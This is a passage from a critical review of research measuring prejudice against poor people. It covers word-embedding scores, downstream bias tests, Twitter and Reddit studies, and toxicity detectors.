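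In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the word "presumption" for treating a distance between vectors as a social concept without checking that it measures the concept. They argue that an embedding mixes the concept with topic, style and many other things, and that ordinary training does nothing to separate them. One check they propose is to score examples that experts already agree how to rate. For aporophobia, that could mean training one embedding on anti-poverty campaign material and another on articles that openly blame the poor. If "contempt" and "fear" scored the same in both, the ABI would be measuring the topic rather than the attitude.

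Another check is to compare the vectors with prejudice measured in some other way. Van Loon and colleagues did this for race, and their results give reason to doubt bias tests based on word embeddings. Areas whose tweets produced vectors with Black names nearer to unpleasant words also had more anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test, with a correlation of 0.23. But three of the five measures they tried correlated with the vectors in the opposite direction from the one expected. For example, areas with more racial resentment in surveys had less anti-Black bias in the vectors.

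The cause turned out to be how rare the names were. Pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, and embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency, so rare names end up near unpleasant words. Once the researchers allowed for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones, the 0.23 fell to 0.06, and none of the five links remained statistically significant. "Poor" and "rich" are both common words, so rarity probably matters less for them. But Curto and her co-authors did not compare their scores with any outside data on attitudes, so it is hard to say what the scores measure.

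### Whether the bias reaches applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested the assumption that bias in word vectors predicts bias in the systems that use them. They trained Word2Vec and FastText embeddings in English and Spanish and measured their bias with WEAT. They then made the embeddings more or less biased by removing certain sentences from the training text or by moving chosen vectors closer together or further apart. They trained a system with each version of the embeddings and measured that system's bias.

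Some of the systems worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and the researchers checked whether they handled a female farmer as well as a male one. Others detected hate speech, and the researchers checked whether they did so equally well for different targets. Across hundreds of trained models, the researchers found no correlation that held in all conditions. In the pronoun task, they found a moderate correlation when the systems used Word2Vec but none when they used FastText. In hate speech detection, they found no overall correlation in English and no overall positive correlation in Spanish.

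The Spanish test of bias against migrants comes closest to testing for aporophobia, because the researchers took its names from a study that had ranked first names by social class. It too showed no general link between bias in the embeddings and bias in the systems that use them. The choice of embedding method could reverse a system's bias. Before any adjustment, hate-speech detectors using FastText were 10 points more precise for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women, while those using Word2Vec were 4 points less precise for abuse aimed at men.

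Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the earlier experiment had compared different biases. For example, its WEAT lists covered school subjects such as maths and art, while the pronoun task was about jobs. Katô and Miyao took their word lists from the test data itself and repeated the analysis with 45 embeddings. The correlation with WEAT was now between 0.83 and 0.91 for pronouns. It stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 for hate speech, perhaps because a hateful word doesn't by itself make a post hateful. Even when WEAT showed no bias, the pronoun system did somewhat better on stereotypical sentences.

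*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also reports that the result depends on the data. An earlier experiment had found a strong link between bias inside a model and bias in its output, but the link almost disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers measured the internal bias on a different dataset.

So bias in vectors can predict bias in a system when both involve the same words and the system's task depends on them. This condition is a problem for the ABI, because the files used to screen loan or job applicants will seldom contain the word "poor". They are more likely to contain an address, a gap in employment or a surname.

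Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested surnames in eight current language models. When the models divided 100 points between levels of social status, they gave upper-class Chilean surnames 6 to 62 more high-status points than common surnames. The models then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed. The name made too little difference to matter in practice in five models, and a small or uncertain difference in the other three. How strongly a model associated surnames with status did not reliably predict how much the name affected its scores (r = 0.20), although eight models are too few to settle the matter.

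This evidence shows that word distances are a bad substitute for testing AI systems, but not that the systems treat poor people fairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good tool for describing human texts. That fits the modest reading of the aporophobia study, that AI reflects society's prejudice, better than the claim that AI spreads it.

### A test that would separate the explanations

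Curto and her co-authors suggest the words "homeless" and "unemployed", which would avoid the "low-quality" sense of "poor". But both words name particular hardships, so "fear" might lie close to them because writers sympathize with the people described. The two words also leave out most poor people, many of whom have homes and jobs.

A sharper test would train separate vectors for the two senses of "poor", using the same text and method. Before training, a researcher could replace "the poor", "poor people" and "poor families" with one made-up word, and "poor quality", "poor results" and "poor performance" with another. If the quality sense explains the published ranking, "mediocre" and "substandard" should stay close to the made-up word for poor quality and move away from the one for poor people. If hostility toward poor people explains it, "inferior" and "disgust" should stay close to the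 word for poor people, and so should "lazy", which would need to be added to the list.

To separate hostility from hardship, the same researcher could add a third made-up word to stand for "the sick" and "sick people". Sick people also suffer, but others blame them less often for their condition. Hardship would be enough to explain why "fear" lay close to the poor if it lay equally close to the sick, but it would not explain why "lazy" and "inferior" lay much closer to the poor, if they did.

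## How the study was received and what later research did

Curto and colleagues presented their scores as the first data showing bias against the poor, and wrote that "there is no evidence about bias against the poor in the existing literature". They cited books by Virginia Eubanks and Cathy O'Neil on automated systems that harm poor people, so the claim must be about measurements of bias. Several researchers had already published measurements of class bias in language data, but Curto and colleagues didn't cite them.

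### Earlier measurements of class

The study closest to Curto's is Rozado (2020). *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* tested seven ready-made embeddings, including the Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter sets that Curto and her co-authors later used. Rozado added up the vectors of several words for each end of the social scale, then subtracted one sum from the other to get a direction in the embedding that runs between the two ends. Rozado then measured where 3,623 words from an established list, which labels each word positive or negative, lay along that direction.

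In Rozado's study, positive words consistently leaned towards high socioeconomic status and negative words towards working-class or middle-class status. Sixteen other word lists gave similar results. Rozado first posted the work as a preprint in May 2019, three years before the aporophobia paper came out.

The low end of Rozado's scale was the working and middle classes, not the poor, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Rozado's test is stronger in other respects. It uses several words for each end of the scale, so a second meaning of any one word affects the result less, and its positive and negative words had already been labelled by other people.

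Rozado was also more hesitant about the word "bias". Most people want to be wealthy and avoid poverty, so negative words might be associated with poverty even if no one despises poor people. Lists of negative words also often mix words for misfortune that invite sympathy, such as "sufferer", with words for bad character that invite hostility, such as "uncompassionate". The same objection applies to the unfavourable words in the 2022 study.

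Sociologists had started measuring class in embeddings even earlier. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans posted an early version of *The Geometry of Culture* (2019) in March 2018. They built a rich–poor direction by averaging many pairs of opposites, then compared the positions of 59 words with survey ratings of how high-class or low-class the words seemed. The correlation was 0.58 for the Google News vectors, so the direction partly matches what people think. The 2022 study has no such comparison. The survey didn't measure hostility to the poor, however, and people can rate opera as upper-class without feeling any.

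Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the rich–poor direction with a moral–immoral one, using a separate embedding trained on books from each decade of the twentieth century. The two directions partly aligned, so words associated with wealth also tended to be associated with morality. *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning* (2020), a study of how embeddings represent obesity, also found a substantial overlap between morality and socioeconomic status. These overlaps are arguably better evidence of class prejudice than the top of the aporophobia ranking, because "immoral" is a judgement of people, while "substandard" usually describes things.

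Nangia and colleagues had looked for class stereotypes in language models in 2020. Their test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine kinds of bias, including bias about socioeconomic status. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but one is about a disadvantaged group and the other about an advantaged one. A model counts as biased if it usually gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability. BERT and two related models were biased by this measure in every category.

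The claim to be first therefore doesn't hold for class bias in general. The 2022 study was new in a narrower sense, because Curto and her co-authors scored Cortina's vocabulary word by word and studied hostility to the poor on its own, whereas Rozado and Nangia had included class among many biases.

### Citations

In June 2026 the research portal of Universitat Ramon Llull listed 36 citations of the 2022 paper in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Two of the citing papers, from 2023 and 2025, are by Curto and new colleagues. Both cite it for the point that language researchers have paid little attention to aporophobia, and the 2025 paper also cites it as an example of work on biases inside AI models. Neither uses the ABI, repeats the measurement, or relies on the contrast between news and Twitter. A 2024 Dutch study on the same subject starts from the 2023 paper and neither cites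 the 2022 one nor uses its method.

### Tweets about poor people

By 2023 Curto had moved to the University of Notre Dame in the United States and was working with three researchers at the National Research Council Canada. In *Aporophobia: An Overlooked Type of Toxic Language Targeting the Poor*, Kiritchenko, Curto and colleagues (2023) collected English tweets over three months in 2022. They searched for expressions that nearly always refer to people, such as "poor families", "homeless" and "on welfare", or "rich people" and "millionaires". They left out the single words "poor" and "rich" because of phrases like "poor results" and "rich dessert". They found 1.3 million tweets about the poor and 1.8 million about the rich.

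They then looked for words that are much more common in the first group. Their formula subtracts one measure of association from another, and it simplifies to

$$s(w) = \log_2 \frac{\text{share of word } w \text{ in the tweets about the poor}}{\text{share of word } w \text{ in the tweets about the rich}}$$

A score of 1 means the word is twice as common in tweets about the poor, and a score of 2 means it is four times as common. The top 100 words score between 3.32 and 9.18, so even the lowest of them is about ten times as common. They include "addicts", "meth", "alcoholics", "schizophrenic", "feces", "urine" and "needles".

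These results avoid the double meaning of "poor" and look quite different from "substandard" and "mediocre". But they have a new problem, because the search for poor people included "homeless" and the search for rich people had no matching word about housing. Much of the list is therefore about living on the street, with words such as "tents", "sidewalk", "encampments" and "blankets". It reveals little about the majority of poor people, who have homes. Kiritchenko and colleagues could have checked this by separately scoring the tweets found through "poor people" or "low-income".

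The researchers also used a program to sort a sample of 600,000 sentences into 142 topics. The topic on drugs and mental illness contained 9,705 items, or 1.6% of the sample, and the one on crime had 5,807. Some of these tweets are plainly hostile, including one that calls for jailing the homeless and setting up work camps. Others oppose such views. The researchers argue that even "not all homeless people are drug addicts" is indirect evidence of prejudice, because nobody would deny a stereotype that didn't exist. Such denials are reasonable evidence that the stereotype exists, but they can't show how many people believe it.

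### Telling prejudice from complaints about prejudice

In the follow-up, *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2025), people labelled 1,816 of the tweets to separate direct aporophobia, where the writer expresses prejudice against the poor, from reports or criticism of other people's aporophobia. They marked 520 (29%) as direct, 723 (40%) as reports or criticism, and 573 (32%) as neither.

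These percentages don't measure how common prejudice is on Twitter. The researchers expected a random sample to contain few hostile tweets, so they picked 15 of the 142 topics for their relevance to aporophobia, including crime, drug abuse and blame. They also tried to take equal numbers of tweets from six regional groups, although Africa, South Asia and Oceania together produced only about 1% of the tweets collected. About 35% of the North American tweets were direct aporophobia, compared with 18% of the South Asian ones, but this comparison also needs care because each region had only 202 to 377 tweets and the mix of topics was not always the same.

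The split between direct and reported prejudice matters more for the 2022 study than the percentages do, because a word embedding cannot separate prejudice from reports or criticism of it. In this sample, 58% of the tweets that concerned aporophobia reported or criticised it.

The new classification also revises how the 2022 paper used Allport's scale. The earlier paper counted words such as "insult" as discrimination and treated their scores on Twitter as a sign of behaviour. The 2025 paper treats every tweet as speech. A tweet can express hostility or fear directly, but it can only report discrimination, physical attack or extermination, because those happen offline. This is a clear improvement, but the paper's example of extermination, "poor people should be euthanized", is a writer's own opinion rather than a report.

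Labelling the tweets was difficult even for people who study the subject. Two annotators working separately agreed on 71% of the tweets, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.57. Annotators choosing labels at random, but at the same rates as these two, would have agreed on about a third of the tweets, and the two annotators covered 57% of the distance from there to perfect agreement.

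Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues then tested whether software could apply the labels. They trained four models of the BERT family on tweets from the first two months and tested them on tweets from the third. The best, RoBERTa, reached an F1 score of 64%. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given nine examples and no further training, reached 63%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

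The researchers suggest that 64% may be enough to track large changes in public attitudes. That seems optimistic, because RoBERTa wrongly labelled more than half of the harmless tweets as direct or reported aporophobia. If 5% of ordinary tweets about the poor concerned aporophobia and the error rate stayed the same, at least nine out of ten flagged tweets would be false alarms. The error rate might be lower on ordinary tweets, since the test set came from topics where the distinction is unusually hard, but someone would have to check that.

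### A study of Reddit

Brate, van Erp and van den Bosch (2024), in *A Bayesian Quantification of Aporophobia and the Aggravating Effect of Low–Wealth Contexts*, tested the 2023 findings on different text, 266 million Reddit comments from early 2015. They searched for nearly the same expressions and found 215,405 comments that mentioned poverty and 258,124 that mentioned wealth. They dropped "the poor" because Reddit users often write things like "the poor kittens".

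They estimated how many times as common each of ten topics that carry a stigma was in the comments about poverty. For the four topics with the largest gaps, they also read samples to see whether commenters applied the stigma to the poor or rich people they mentioned. The table gives their 99% credible intervals. Each has a 99% probability of containing the true ratio if their assumptions are right.

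| Topic | Times as common in comments about poverty | Times as common when applied to the people mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Mental illness | 9.0 to 13.2 | 14.3 to 51.0 |
| Drug testing | 6.8 to 14.3 | 14.9 to 58.0 |
| Addiction | 5.4 to 8.8 | 7.9 to 22.5 |
| Heroin | 3.0 to 4.6 | 4.5 to 12.5 |
| Obesity | 1.9 to 2.7 | Not estimated |
| Encounters with police | 1.2 to 2.4 | Not estimated |
| Prison | 1.2 to 1.7 | Not estimated |

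The first four associations are strong and match the Twitter results. But Brate and colleagues found that nearly all the comments on mental illness, addiction and heroin were about homelessness, and that the ones on drug testing were about welfare claimants. Someone can write that many homeless people need psychiatric care, or object to drug tests for claimants, without contempt. The ratios therefore show which subjects come up with poverty, but not what the writers felt about poor people.

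The study also tested whether bias against the poor makes racism worse, a question the 2022 paper had left to others. The researchers built three statistical models of how mentions of poverty, Black people and a stigmatised topic might influence one another, and used them to simulate what would happen if more comments mentioned poverty. In the first model, comments about Black people then mentioned police more often. In the second, they mentioned both police and prison more often. These effects were weak, and there was no effect in the third model.

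Even the positive results are hard to read as prejudice. Of 50 sampled comments that mentioned Black people, poverty and police together, 38 discussed the police targeting Black people, and many of the writers may have been objecting to that discrimination.

### Measuring attitudes directly

All of these studies infer attitudes from text. Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues acknowledge that text shows what people say, not what they think, and suggest adding an implicit association test about poverty. IQS now hosts one, the *Aporophobia Implicit Association Test (AporoIAT)*, with Flavio Comim as the contact. It is open to adults and begins with questions about their explicit beliefs and attitudes towards the poor. The welcome page gives no results. If enough people in different places took the test, researchers could compare their scores with embeddings made from local text, as van Loon and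 colleagues did for race.

### Language models

Research on class bias in language models measures several different things. CrowS-Pairs tests for stereotypes about people described as poor in the test sentence, so it comes closest to measuring an attitude. Abdullah X's experiment with Chilean surnames measured guesses about a person's status and whether a name affects decisions.

A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, it might correctly associate a surname with poorer families and still score the applicant fairly, or it might make no such association but write insulting descriptions of anyone a user calls poor.

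The work on tweets suggests another possible harm, that moderation software may miss abuse of poor people. Kiritchenko and colleagues argue that standard datasets of toxic comments contain too few examples aimed at the poor, and that the people who label them often overlook the subtler ones. Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues tried two existing toxicity and hate speech detectors on their tweets, and both did badly at identifying aporophobia. This is more direct evidence about working AI systems than the distances between words measured in the 2022 study. It doesn't yet show that the software protects poor people less than others, partly because most aporophobic posts don't break the platforms' rules. To show that, researchers would need to give the detectors equally abusive posts about the poor and about other groups, and compare how many they catch.
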